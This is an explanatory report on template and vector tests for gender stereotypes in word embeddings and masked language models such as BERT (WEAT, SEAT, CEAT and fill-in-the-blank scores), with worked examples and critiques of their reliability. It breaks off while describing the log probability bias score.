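# Template tests for gender stereotypes in masked language models

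## What did the first bias tests measure in word vectors?

Language models learn grammar and facts from large bodies of text, along with the text's associations, including stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. A bias test measures the strength of such an association in a trained model. Many of the tests for BERT and related models, which learn by predicting hidden words, use templates. A template is a sentence with an open slot, such as "[MASK] is a zookeeper", and the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to "he" and "she" in that slot. Template tests grew out of earlier tests for a simpler kind of model, which represents each word as a single fixed vector, or list of numbers. Several of the problems with templates first appeared in those earlier tests, where they are easier to see.

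### Words as fixed lists of numbers

A static word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every sentence. The best-known programs for making these vectors are word2vec and GloVe. Both record which words occur near each other in a large body of text and give similar lists to words with similar neighbours. Much of the early bias work used word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. The largest GloVe set was trained on 840 billion words of web pages. The information is in how the vectors relate to each other, since no single number in a vector means anything on its own.

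The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it makes the result depend only on their directions. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

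Suppose each word had only two numbers, one for gender and one for rank, with man at (1, 0), woman at (−1, 0), king at (1, 5) and queen at (−1, 5). The cosine of king and queen is then (−1 + 25)/26, or about 0.92, while the cosine of king and man is about 0.20. The same formula applies to real word vectors, although their axes have no labels, and "man" and "woman" lie close together because the two words occur in much the same contexts.

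### Analogies and the gender direction

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who created word2vec, proposed using analogies to check the quality of word vectors. To complete "man is to king as woman is to x", one takes the vector for king, subtracts the vector for man and adds the vector for woman. In the toy space this gives (1, 5) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 5), which is the vector for queen. With real vectors the sum almost never equals a word's vector, so the program returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the sum.

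Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used analogies as evidence of gender bias in word vectors. The same Google News vectors that complete "man is to king as woman is to x" with "queen" also complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to x" with "nurse".

To avoid picking the questions by hand, the team also wrote a procedure that starts with only "she" and "he" and searches for pairs of words that differ in the same way. It scores each pair x, y by the cosine between (she − he) and (x − y), but gives zero to pairs whose vectors are further apart than a threshold, to exclude unrelated words. Ten US crowdworkers then judged each of the 150 best-scoring pairs. For 72 pairs, at least five workers called the pair an appropriate gender analogy (queen and king,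 waitress and waiter), and for 29, at least five saw a gender stereotype (nurse and surgeon, sewing and carpentry).

Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured gender bias in single words, a test less famous than the analogies but more useful for later work. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction, then used the cosine between a profession's vector and that direction to measure how far the profession leans towards either pronoun. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were at the "he" end. Because the words in a single pair can have unrelated meanings ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation), the team built a more reliable gender direction from ten pairs, including woman and man, daughter and son, and Mary and John. They took the single direction that accounts for most of the variation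 among the ten differences. Over 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with this direction was 0.08.

Whether such a lean is a stereotype depends on what people think of the profession, so the team had ten crowdworkers rate each occupation word as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, which gave every word a score from 0 to 10. The rank correlation between these ratings and the positions on the she–he line was 0.51, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The paper calls this a strong correlation. It is solid evidence of a connection, but the vectors and the crowd still disagree on many professions. Later tests, including tests of BERT, reuse these ratings to choose professions with a known stereotype.

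Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that counting how often "nurse" occurs next to "female" and "male" is misleading, because writers leave out what readers already expect. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so direct counts would associate "nurse" more with "male". The vector for "nurse" is nevertheless closer to "female", since it also reflects all the other words that surround the word.

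### Why "doctor" could not be the answer

The analogies soon drew criticism. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) pointed out that the standard code excludes the words in the question from its search, which few readers of the famous examples knew. When someone asks "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the program can return any word in the vocabulary except man, woman and doctor.

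The toy space shows how much this matters. Let its second number now stand for medicine instead of rank, and put doctor at (1, 5) and nurse at (−4, 5). Doctor − man + woman lands on (−1, 5). The cosine of that point with doctor is 0.92, and with nurse 0.89, so the nearest word is doctor. A program that may not return doctor will return nurse, and the result looks like a stereotype. Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that it could return the input words and repeated the well-known queries on the Google News vectors:

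| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : x | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : x | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : x | homemaker | computer programmer |

The rule against returning an input word was meant for questions like those in Mikolov's test set, where the one correct answer differs from all the input words, as in "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to x". Without the rule, accuracy on that set fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the program returned one of the input words, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". So even in textbook cases, subtracting "man" and adding "woman" moves the vector only slightly. In a question about professions, where the unbiased answer is the profession itself, the rule excludes that answer.

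Bolukbasi and colleagues had described the problem in an appendix, where they write that the closest word is often the input word and that the usual definition rules it out. Kai-Wei Chang, the paper's second author, answered the objection in May 2019 by saying that this was exactly why they had designed a different algorithm. That is a fair reply for the 150 generated pairs, but not for the analogy in the paper's title, which came from the ordinary arithmetic. The different algorithm can never list "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", because if x and y are the same word, their difference is zero and so is the score. Its results also depend on its settings. When Nissim and colleagues used it to find the female counterpart of "doctor", they got "midwife" with the original threshold and vocabulary, "nurse" or "doctors" with a slightly stricter threshold, and "gynecologist" when they increased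 the vocabulary from 50,000 to 100,000 words.

Researchers can also be tempted to report the answer they were looking for. The worst case that Nissim and colleagues describe concerns race. In a 2019 paper, Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their query backwards. The vectors returned "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", but the paper printed the reverse, "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", as an example of prejudice against black people. Later versions corrected the mistake, but some of their examples still used a word from further down the list of answers instead of the top one.

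Nissim and colleagues do not doubt that word vectors contain gender stereotypes, but they object to using analogies as the proof. Their objection does not apply to the positions of the professions on the she–he line, because that measurement involves no search and excludes no answer, so a profession with no lean scores zero. In the toy space, the cosine with the woman–man direction is −0.20 for doctor and 0.62 for nurse, whatever the analogy program returns. Nor does the objection affect the agreement with the crowd ratings, or the finding that word2vec and GloVe, trained on different texts, put the professions in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81). The count of stereotyped pairs is still somewhat useful for comparing two runs, since the ban on identical words applies to both. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from the vectors of gender-neutral words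 and ran the same procedure again, the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

A test from psychology offered an alternative to both the search and the hand-picked example. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, with two categories sharing one response. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explain in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that people are much quicker to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than to do the reverse. Psychologists use the difference in reaction time to measure how closely two ideas are linked in a person's mind.

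The finished version of that draft appeared in 2017. In it Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, put cosine similarity in the place of reaction time and named the result the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT ("embedding" is another word for a vector of this kind). It uses four lists of words. X and Y are the two lists under comparison, for instance mathematics words and arts words. A and B are the two poles, for instance male and female terms. For a single word w, the association is the mean cosine with the words in A minus the mean cosine with the words in B:

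$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A and B stay the same throughout a test, so s(w) can stand for this association from here on. The test statistic adds up the associations in X and subtracts those in Y:

$$S(X,Y)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

The effect size d expresses the gap between the two lists in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

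Here the two barred terms are the mean associations of the words in X and in Y, and σ is the standard deviation of the associations of all the words in both lists together. The effect size cannot go above 2 or below −2. For the p-value one pools the words of X and Y, divides the pool into two equal lists in every possible way, and finds the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the real one:

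$$p=\Pr_i\,[\,S(X_i,Y_i)>S(X,Y)\,]$$

A small p-value means that a random division of the same words would seldom separate them so well.

Take X = {engineer, carpenter}, Y = {nurse, librarian}, A = {he, man} and B = {she, woman}, with these invented cosines:

| Word | Mean cosine with he, man | Mean cosine with she, woman | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| carpenter | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
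| nurse | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| librarian | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The mean association is 0.15 in X and −0.15 in Y, a gap of 0.30. The standard deviation of all four associations is 0.187, so d = 0.30/0.187, or about 1.6, a very large effect by the usual convention that 0.8 is large. The statistic S is 0.60. Four words can be divided into two ordered pairs in six ways, and the other five divisions all give an S below 0.60, so the formula gives p = 0. This is weak evidence with so few words, because a random division has a one in six chance of giving the largest S. The original gender tests used eight words in each list, which allows 12,870 divisions.

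Caliskan and colleagues took their lists from the psychological studies they wanted to reproduce, which kept them from choosing words to suit the result. The career list, for example, runs from "executive" and "management" to "salary" and "office", and the family list includes "home", "parents" and "wedding". They ran every test on GloVe and again on word2vec. The three gender tests came out as follows, with p-values rounded up:

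| Test | Effect size in people (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, with career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 (p = 0.001) | 1.89 (p = 0.0001) |
| Mathematics and arts, with male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 (p = 0.018) | 0.97 (p = 0.027) |
| Science and arts, with male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 (p = 0.01) | 1.24 (p = 0.01) |

Male names lie closer to career words and female names to family words, and mathematics and science lie closer to male terms than the arts do. The effect sizes in the columns for people and for vectors have the same unit but measure different things. In an IAT the effect size reflects variation among human subjects, while in WEAT the "subjects" are words, so an effect of 1.81 does not mean GloVe is more biased than the 39,000 people who took the career test online.

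Caliskan and colleagues used a variant of the test for single words to examine professions more directly. For 50 occupations, they compared the word's gender association in GloVe with the percentage of women among US workers in that job in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. The vectors therefore track the actual make-up of the workforce, so it is impossible to tell from a high score for "nurse" alone whether it reflects a stereotype or the share of nurses who are women.

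Caliskan and colleagues call the words in X and Y targets and those in A and B attributes. The gendered words are therefore targets in the career test and attributes in the other two. Later papers use both terms for gendered words. In this report, the target is always the gendered word, and the attribute is the thing associated with it, usually a profession.

### What moves the score besides stereotypes

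WEAT compares two lists of words, so it cannot detect a lean that both lists share. If every profession leaned towards "he" by the same extra amount, that amount would cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. The standard deviation would not change either, so d would stay the same. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, borrow the terms "skew" for a lean that all words share on average and "stereotype" for a difference between groups of words. WEAT detects only stereotype. The average cosine with the gender direction that Bolukbasi's team computed mixes the two, since a general lean towards "he" and a split between male and female professions can produce the same average.

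The choice of words can decide a test's result. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, examined the extreme case of one word per list. The effect size is then the difference between two association scores divided by their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the difference, so it is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. In one of their examples, "dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.001 in their association with "womanly" and "manly", but the effect size is still 2. They could also reverse a result by changing the words used as poles. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the poles are "masculine" and "feminine" but more female when they are "man" and "woman", and the formula gives p = 0 both times. Nobody runs a serious test on single words, and results from an earlier study's eight-word lists are much harder to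 manipulate, but longer lists do not remove the sensitivity to word choice. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) treats this sensitivity as a known property of such measures and handles it by resampling the word lists many times.

Word frequency is a more awkward problem, because it looks so much like bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues show where it enters. Suppose a word w has exactly the same connection in the text with a male word x and a female word y, so that the products w·x and w·y have the same value k. Its association is then

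$$s(w)=\frac{k}{\|w\|}\left(\frac{1}{\|x\|}-\frac{1}{\|y\|}\right)$$

Unless k is zero, the result is zero only if x and y have the same length, and a vector's length depends on how often its word occurs. A perfectly neutral word therefore gets a nonzero gender score whenever the male and female words differ in frequency. This error does not cancel between X and Y as a constant would, because k and the length of w vary from word to word.

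Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that differences in word frequency mostly don't affect gender tests, because pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most texts. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports counts that show a large difference for some pairs. In the English Wikipedia of 2021, "boy" and "girl" are close, at 124,000 and 142,000 occurrences, but "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Both pronouns are in the standard WEAT lists.

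To isolate the effect of word frequency, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but makes its neighbours arbitrary, which removes any stereotypes. They trained new vectors on five shuffled copies and measured the gender association of every word, which should have been zero. Instead, frequent words leaned male, more so the more frequent they were, with large effects from about 10,000 occurrences upwards. Under GloVe, rare words leaned female. A set of professions that are common in print could therefore look male next to a set of rare ones because of frequency alone. Frequency can also distort tests of race. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) traces an apparent link between the negativity of Black names in regional text and racial attitudes in those regions to the rarity of the names.

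Valentini and colleagues distinguish differences in word frequency from stereotypes, which matters for every later test. If a text mentions "he" three times as often as "she", that is a bias in its own right, and anyone can measure it by counting. A stereotype is a difference in the contexts where men and women appear, so a measure of stereotypes should not change with the counts. Valentini and colleagues found that a measure based directly on how often words occur together shows no clear dependence on frequency, though it leans slightly male throughout. However, it misses links through synonyms and shared neighbours, which vectors were attractive for capturing in a word like "nurse".

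Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a different fix: keeping the length of the vectors and taking their dot product with the gender direction. This measure let them compare the vectors with the training text. On average, word2vec's main training method made most words no more gendered than they were in the text, but it amplified the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse". Schröder and colleagues doubt that length matters for fairness in practice, and note that some applications, such as document clustering, use cosines anyway. Bias tests for those applications should measure the cosine, regardless of what produced it.

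Another weakness of cosines, which is worse in newer models, is that they are informative only if the vectors spread out fairly evenly in all directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found an average cosine of 0.19 between randomly sampled GloVe vectors, but 0.997 between those of GPT-2, an early text-generating model whose vectors nearly all point the same way. They rescaled the vectors of seven models to even out the spread and reran the ten original WEAT tests on each. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost significance, and effects grew in some tests and shrank in others. WEAT is still widely used. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies it to job advertisements with two current embedding models, as supporting evidence alongside tests of how chat models behave.

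### Masked language models

All these measurements rely on word vectors, and a static model gives each word exactly one, learned from all its uses. Caliskan and colleagues mention this as a limitation, since names like "Will" are also ordinary words. It may also affect the field's favourite example, "nurse", which is both a profession and a verb for feeding a baby. Some of the word's association with "she" could come from the verb.

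BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, works differently. It is a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides of them. RoBERTa and the Dutch RobBERT are later models of the same kind. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (2018) explains that the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and the model has to recover the originals. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with the marker [MASK], so that "this movie is great" becomes "this movie is [MASK]". It replaces another 10% with random tokens and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The marker never occurs when people later adapt the model to a practical task, and the random and unchanged tokens keep the model from depending on it.

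For each chosen position the model computes a vector from the whole sentence, and from that vector a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(w\mid\text{sentence})=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v}e^{z_v}}$$

Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. If the hidden word is "great", the penalty is 2.3 when the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and 0.7 when it gave 0.5. Training lowers the average penalty through millions of small adjustments to the model. Given "[MASK] is a zookeeper", the trained model returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It might give 0.4 to "he" and 0.1 to "she", and spread the rest over words like "this" and "father". These probabilities are predictions about text, and a zookeeper's sex is only one of the things that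 make a word likely there.

The model starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, and each layer mixes in information from the other tokens in the sentence. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) stresses that this information comes from the words after a token as well as those before it. The result is a contextual vector, the list of numbers the model gives a word in one sentence. "Nurse" has different vectors in "the nurse took his pulse" and "she stopped to nurse the baby", and also in any two sentences about hospitals.

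Researchers must choose which of a word's vectors to use before they can apply WEAT. Ono and colleagues sample up to 20 Wikipedia sentences that contain the word and average its vectors over them. In 2019, Chandler May and colleagues instead put each word into a simple sentence such as "This is a nurse" and applied WEAT to the vector of the sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) scores the WEAT word lists by the probabilities the model gives for a blank, rather than by vectors. In all three methods, the surrounding words are part of the measurement, so choosing different sentences can change the score.

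## Why do these tests give unclear results on BERT's vectors?

WEAT needs a fixed vector for each word, which BERT does not have. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore moved the test from words to sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, puts each word on the WEAT lists into a few short templates, takes one vector for each finished sentence, and applies the WEAT formulas to the sets of sentence vectors. The familiar gender associations still appear with static vectors, but most of them nearly disappear with BERT. Two tests of nearly the same stereotype also disagree on BERT, and researchers who repeated the method on it got different numbers.

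### Neutral and loaded templates

The career test compares eight male names, from John to Bill, with eight female names, from Amy to Donna. Each name goes into eight templates, including "This is [name]", "[name] is here" and "The person's name is [name]", so each list of eight names becomes 64 sentences. The career and family words go into similar templates, such as "This is a [word]" and "The [word] is there".

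BERT places a marker, written [CLS], in front of every text and computes vectors for the marker and the words. May and colleagues use the marker's vector from the last layer as the vector of the whole sentence. The association of "This is Amy" is its mean cosine with the career sentences minus its mean cosine with the family sentences, and the effect size compares the 64 sentences about men with the 64 about women. GloVe has no sentence vectors, so for comparison they average its vectors for the words in each sentence. They also run the tests with each word alone as the input, which for GloVe is the original WEAT.

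The templates use words like "this" and "here", which refer to something without describing it. May and colleagues call such sentences semantically bleached; they are also called neutral templates. In ordinary text, "nurse" appears in sentences about hospitals, patients and often women, and a sentence vector would reflect all of that. The neutral wording is supposed to make the vector reflect only what the model associates with the word itself.

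May and colleagues also deliberately wrote templates that carry meaning. In 2004 the psychologist Madeline Heilman and colleagues had found that people like women who clearly succeed in a typically male job less than equally successful men. When the success is in doubt, people judge the women less competent than the men. To test for the difference in likability, May and colleagues put names into "[name] is an engineer with superior technical skills" and adjectives such as "honest" and "abrasive" into "The engineer is [word]". To test for the difference in competence, they shortened the name template to "[name] is an engineer" and used adjectives of competence. They call these templates unbleached because the context is part of the stereotype. As a control, they put the same names and adjectives into neutral templates to see whether an effect depends on the engineering job or comes from gender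 alone.

### What BERT scored

The table gives some of the effect sizes for GloVe and the large version of BERT. Positive numbers mean the expected association, such as men with careers or flowers with pleasant words.

| Test | Input | GloVe | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | words alone | 1.81 | 0.21 |
| | neutral sentences | 1.74 | 0.08 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | words alone | 1.50 | 0.22 |
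| | neutral sentences | 1.56 | 0.62 |
| Male and female names, competent and incompetent | words alone | 1.62 | −0.81 |
| | neutral sentences | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| | engineer sentences | 0.84 | 1.17 |

The career stereotype, one of the strongest effects in GloVe, almost disappears in BERT. The competence scores run from −0.81, which puts women closer to competence, to 1.17, which puts men closer. With eight items in each list, dividing the items at random typically moves the effect size by about 0.5 in either direction, so much of that range could be chance. The 1.17 is significant at the 1% level on its own, but not after May and colleagues correct for the large number of tests they ran. The only BERT score in the table that is still significant after the correction is the 0.62 for flowers and insects.

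The tests that compare mathematics with the arts and science with the arts make it doubtful that a weak score simply means a less biased model. Their lists are the same size, and a model that links one of the two subjects with men should link the other with men too. GloVe does this with both single words and sentences, and its p-value for sentences is 0.00001 in both tests. For BERT's sentence vectors, the p-value is 0.00001 for mathematics but 0.14 for science. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, shows the opposite pattern, with 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science.

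The smallest of these p-values are also weaker evidence than they appear. SEAT's permutation test shuffles sentences individually, which treats eight sentences about John as eight separate pieces of evidence. Putting GloVe's words into templates adds no information about gender or careers, and the career effect falls slightly, from 1.81 to 1.74. Yet only the sentence version remains significant after correction for multiple tests, because its lists are eight times as long. Shuffling whole names, with each name's sentences kept together, would avoid this. However, the inflated count cannot fully explain BERT's contradictory results, since GloVe's results were consistent under the same procedure.

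### Why a low score does not clear the model

May and colleagues warn against reading the low scores as an absence of bias, because SEAT, like WEAT, can detect bias but cannot rule it out. BERT learned from ordinary text, and its training was not designed to remove stereotypes, so they see no reason to assume that the stereotypes are missing. A test that uses particular names, career words and sentences may miss stereotypes that other words or sentences would reveal.

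Hardly anyone doubts that English text associates pleasant things more with flowers than with insects. Yet with single words as input, BERT's score for this association is 0.22 and not significant, almost the same as its 0.21 for careers. A procedure that misses the flower association could easily miss one between men and careers.

May and colleagues offer two explanations for the erratic results. The first is that the templates may not be neutral. People write "This is John" and "John is there" with different frequency, and a template may interact with the word in it, so that sentences meant to represent one idea end up with quite different vectors. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) later tested whether bleached templates leave the scores unaffected. Template effects cannot explain the odd results with single words, where there is no template. The second explanation, that the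 cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for these vectors, covers both cases. It fits Kawin Ethayarajh's finding, published later in 2019, that the vectors of models like BERT and GPT-2 point in a narrow range of directions, which leaves their cosines little room to differ.

The choice of the [CLS] marker's vector may also contribute to the unclear results. During training, BERT uses this vector for a second task, judging whether one passage follows another. That task doesn't require the vector to record exactly which name or noun a short sentence contains.

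### Using the word's own vector

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates and formulas but changed the vector. From "This is Amy" they take BERT's vector for "Amy" instead of the vector for [CLS]. This vector still depends on the rest of the sentence, but it represents the word being tested. If BERT splits a word into several pieces, they use the first piece's vector. Others average the pieces' vectors. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) describes software for European languages that offers both options as well as the [CLS] vector.

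Tan and Celis also added a test of professions. It pairs male and female names with stereotypically male and female occupations, which they took from WinoBias, a set of test sentences based on US labour statistics. Their effect sizes for gender in the base and large versions of BERT were:

| Test | Base, sentence vector | Base, word vector | Large, sentence vector | Large, word vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
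| Names, career and family | −0.74 | 0.67 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics and arts, gender terms | −0.10 | 0.98 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Science and arts, gender terms | 0.11 | 1.02 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Names, occupations | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

With word vectors, all four effects in the base version point in the stereotypical direction, as one would expect, and the results for mathematics and science are now consistent. Changing only the vector turns the career score from clearly negative to clearly positive. In the large version, the improvement is much weaker, and the results for mathematics and science are still inconsistent. Tan and Celis generally saw fewer significant effects in the larger models, but they caution against concluding from so few models that size reduces bias.

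Tests on word vectors also miss effects that tests on sentence vectors detect. Across six contextual models and tests of gender, race and other traits, Tan and Celis counted 93 cases with a significant effect for at least one kind of vector. In 34 of them only the word vector showed the effect, in 24 only the sentence vector did, and in 35 both did. They recommend using both kinds, which lowers the risk of overlooking a bias. But running two tests also raises the risk of finding a bias by chance, so a researcher who uses both needs a stricter significance threshold.

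Tan and Celis remark that none of their negative effects is significant. This is uninformative, because the permutation test counts only divisions that score higher than the real one. An effect of −0.74 will always have a large p-value in such a test, however reliable it is, so the test cannot distinguish a model with no association from one with the reverse association.

The choice of gendered words also matters. When Tan and Celis replace the names in the career test with terms such as "man" and "she", the word-vector score for BERT's base version falls from 0.67 to 0.09. Both tests use the templates and cosine similarity that May and colleagues had blamed for unclear results.

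### Sampling ordinary sentences

Guo and Caliskan (2020) abandoned the templates in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, pointing out that a bias can appear in one context and not in another. BERT completes "Men excel in [MASK]" with "science" and the same sentence about women with "sports", but it fills in "wit" for both the man and the woman when the sentence is about what they are known for. A score from a handful of templates is therefore one of many the model could have produced.

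Their method, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), estimates the whole range of values. They collected sentences containing the WEAT words from 500 million comments posted in 2014 on Reddit, a discussion site. For each draw, the program picks a random sentence for each word, takes the word's vector from that sentence, and computes the ordinary WEAT effect size. The program makes 10,000 draws because no program could try every combination. Even 20 words with two sentences each give more than a million combinations.

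CEAT combines the draws with a random-effects model, a method from medicine and psychology for pooling studies whose true effects may differ. The combined effect is a weighted average of the effect sizes d of the single draws:

$$\text{combined effect}=\frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

V is the estimated variance within a draw, and the second term in the denominator is the variance between draws. Noisier draws therefore get less weight. The spread of the draws also indicates how much the association depends on context. It was wider in BERT than in the older model ELMo, and widest in GPT-2.

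Guo and Caliskan ran every test twice, once with sentences drawn at random for each model and once with the same sentences for all models. Between the first run and the second, BERT's career effect fell from 0.92 to 0.41, its mathematics effect fell from 0.41 to 0.20, and its science effect changed direction, from −0.07 to 0.17. Guo and Caliskan describe the variation between the two kinds of sample as low, which is hard to reconcile with a career effect that fell by more than half.

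All six results have p-values below 10⁻³⁰, including the two for science that contradict each other. The p-values are this small because of the number of draws, which the researcher chooses. The standard error of the combined effect shrinks with the square root of that number. If the effects of single draws have a variance of 0.25, then with 10,000 draws the standard error is 0.5/100, or 0.005, and even an effect of −0.07 is 14 standard errors from zero. When Guo and Caliskan used 1,000 draws, the combined effects changed by less than 0.1, but five results across their models were no longer significant. More draws add no new names or career words, so the p-value concerns only the average over sentences for one fixed set of words. This makes the size of the effect much more informative.

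Ordinary sentences can also contain gender cues, which neutral templates were meant to exclude. In "she works nights as a nurse", BERT's vector for "nurse" includes information from "she". If Reddit users often write about nurses in such sentences, the score will partly reflect their comments as well as what BERT learned in training. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that Reddit has its own biases. They interpret the negative effects as a sign that some test words occur more often in contexts that go against the stereotype.

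### Repeating the measurements

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran all three methods and found that part of the confusion came from a programming error. The software for ELMo takes a list of words, but the original SEAT code gave it each sentence as a single string, so ELMo treated every character as a separate word (explained in the paper's appendix). Tan and Celis had built on the same code, so their tests had the same error. Correcting it changed ELMo's career effect from −0.38 to 1.38 with sentence vectors and from −0.10 to 1.41 with word vectors, so a model that had seemed almost free of gender bias now had one of the largest effects.

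The error also weakens part of the original case against SEAT. May and colleagues had found that ELMo's p-values fell across three race tests where they should have risen, and took this as a sign that the word lists did not represent coherent ideas to the model. The faulty input may have caused that pattern. It did not affect BERT, whose scores on the career test vary a great deal between studies:

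| BERT version and vector | Sentences | Study | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, sentence vector | templates | May and colleagues | 0.08 |
| Large, sentence vector | templates | Tan and Celis | −0.57 |
| Base, sentence vector | templates | May and colleagues, as listed by Husse and Spitz | −0.34 |
| Base, sentence vector | templates | Tan and Celis | −0.74 |
| Base, sentence vector | templates | Husse and Spitz | 1.05 |
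| Base, word vector | templates | Tan and Celis | 0.67 |
| Base, word vector | templates | Husse and Spitz | 0.47 |
| Base, word vector | Reddit, same for all models | Guo and Caliskan | 0.41 |
| Base, word vector | Reddit | Husse and Spitz | 0.35 |

Three teams measured the association between men and careers in the base version of BERT, using the same kind of vector and nearly the same templates, and got scores of −0.34, −0.74 and 1.05. Husse and Spitz call the differences for BERT slight and attribute them to their cleaned-up templates and to variations in the model, but a change from −0.34 to 1.05 is not slight. If cleaning up the templates can change the sentence-vector score that much, the score can't establish whether BERT links men with careers.

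The word-vector scores are much closer together, with or without templates, and all are in the stereotypical direction. This is the best evidence for the two repairs, at least for the base version of BERT. Husse and Spitz also recommend word vectors, and they found that it hardly matters which piece of a split word one uses. Across their eight bias tests, BERT's word-vector and sentence-vector scores were negatively correlated, at −0.44. For gender, they prefer terms like "woman" to names, because names also carry information about age, religion and ethnicity. In Tan and Celis's career test, the score dropped from 0.67 to 0.09 with such terms, which suggests that the choice of terms can also determine the result.

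SEAT nevertheless became the most popular measure for methods not tied to a particular task, according to *MABEL* (2022), which proposes a way of reducing gender bias. *MABEL* does not use it as a main measure, however, because of doubts about its predictive value. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, questions whether neutral templates or CEAT's sentences can capture anything beyond word associations, such as derogatory language or worse performance for some groups. A more recent obstacle is access to the vectors. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten audit tools on ten frontier models and leaves out tests of a model's internals, partly because the models' public interfaces do not supply the vectors those tests need.

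Neither fix addresses the suspicion that the cosine is the wrong measure. Tan and Celis changed the vector, and Guo and Caliskan changed the sentences, but both still compare the directions of vectors, and BERT was not trained to make such comparisons meaningful. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* replaces cosines with BERT's predictions of hidden words, which the model is trained to make.

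## How does a fill-in-the-blank test score a stereotype?

The most direct way to find which pronoun BERT associates with a profession is to mask the pronoun, as in "[MASK] is a programmer", and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". The researcher does not have to choose a vector or rely on cosine similarity. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* recommends scores of this kind partly because they remove that source of variation. The researcher must still turn the two probabilities into a measure of stereotyping, which is difficult because "he" may be more likely than "she" whatever the profession.

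### The log probability bias score

Keita Kurita and colleagues proposed the best-known answer in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. Their procedure has four steps, shown here for the target "he" and the attribute "programmer":

1. Write a template that links the two, such as "[TARGET] is a [ATTRIBUTE]".
2. Hide the target and get the probability of "he" in "[MASK] is a programmer". This is p<sub>tgt</sub>.
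3. Hide the attribute as well and get the probability of "he" in the first blank of "[MASK] is a [MASK]". This is p<sub>prior</sub>, the pronoun prior.
4. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.

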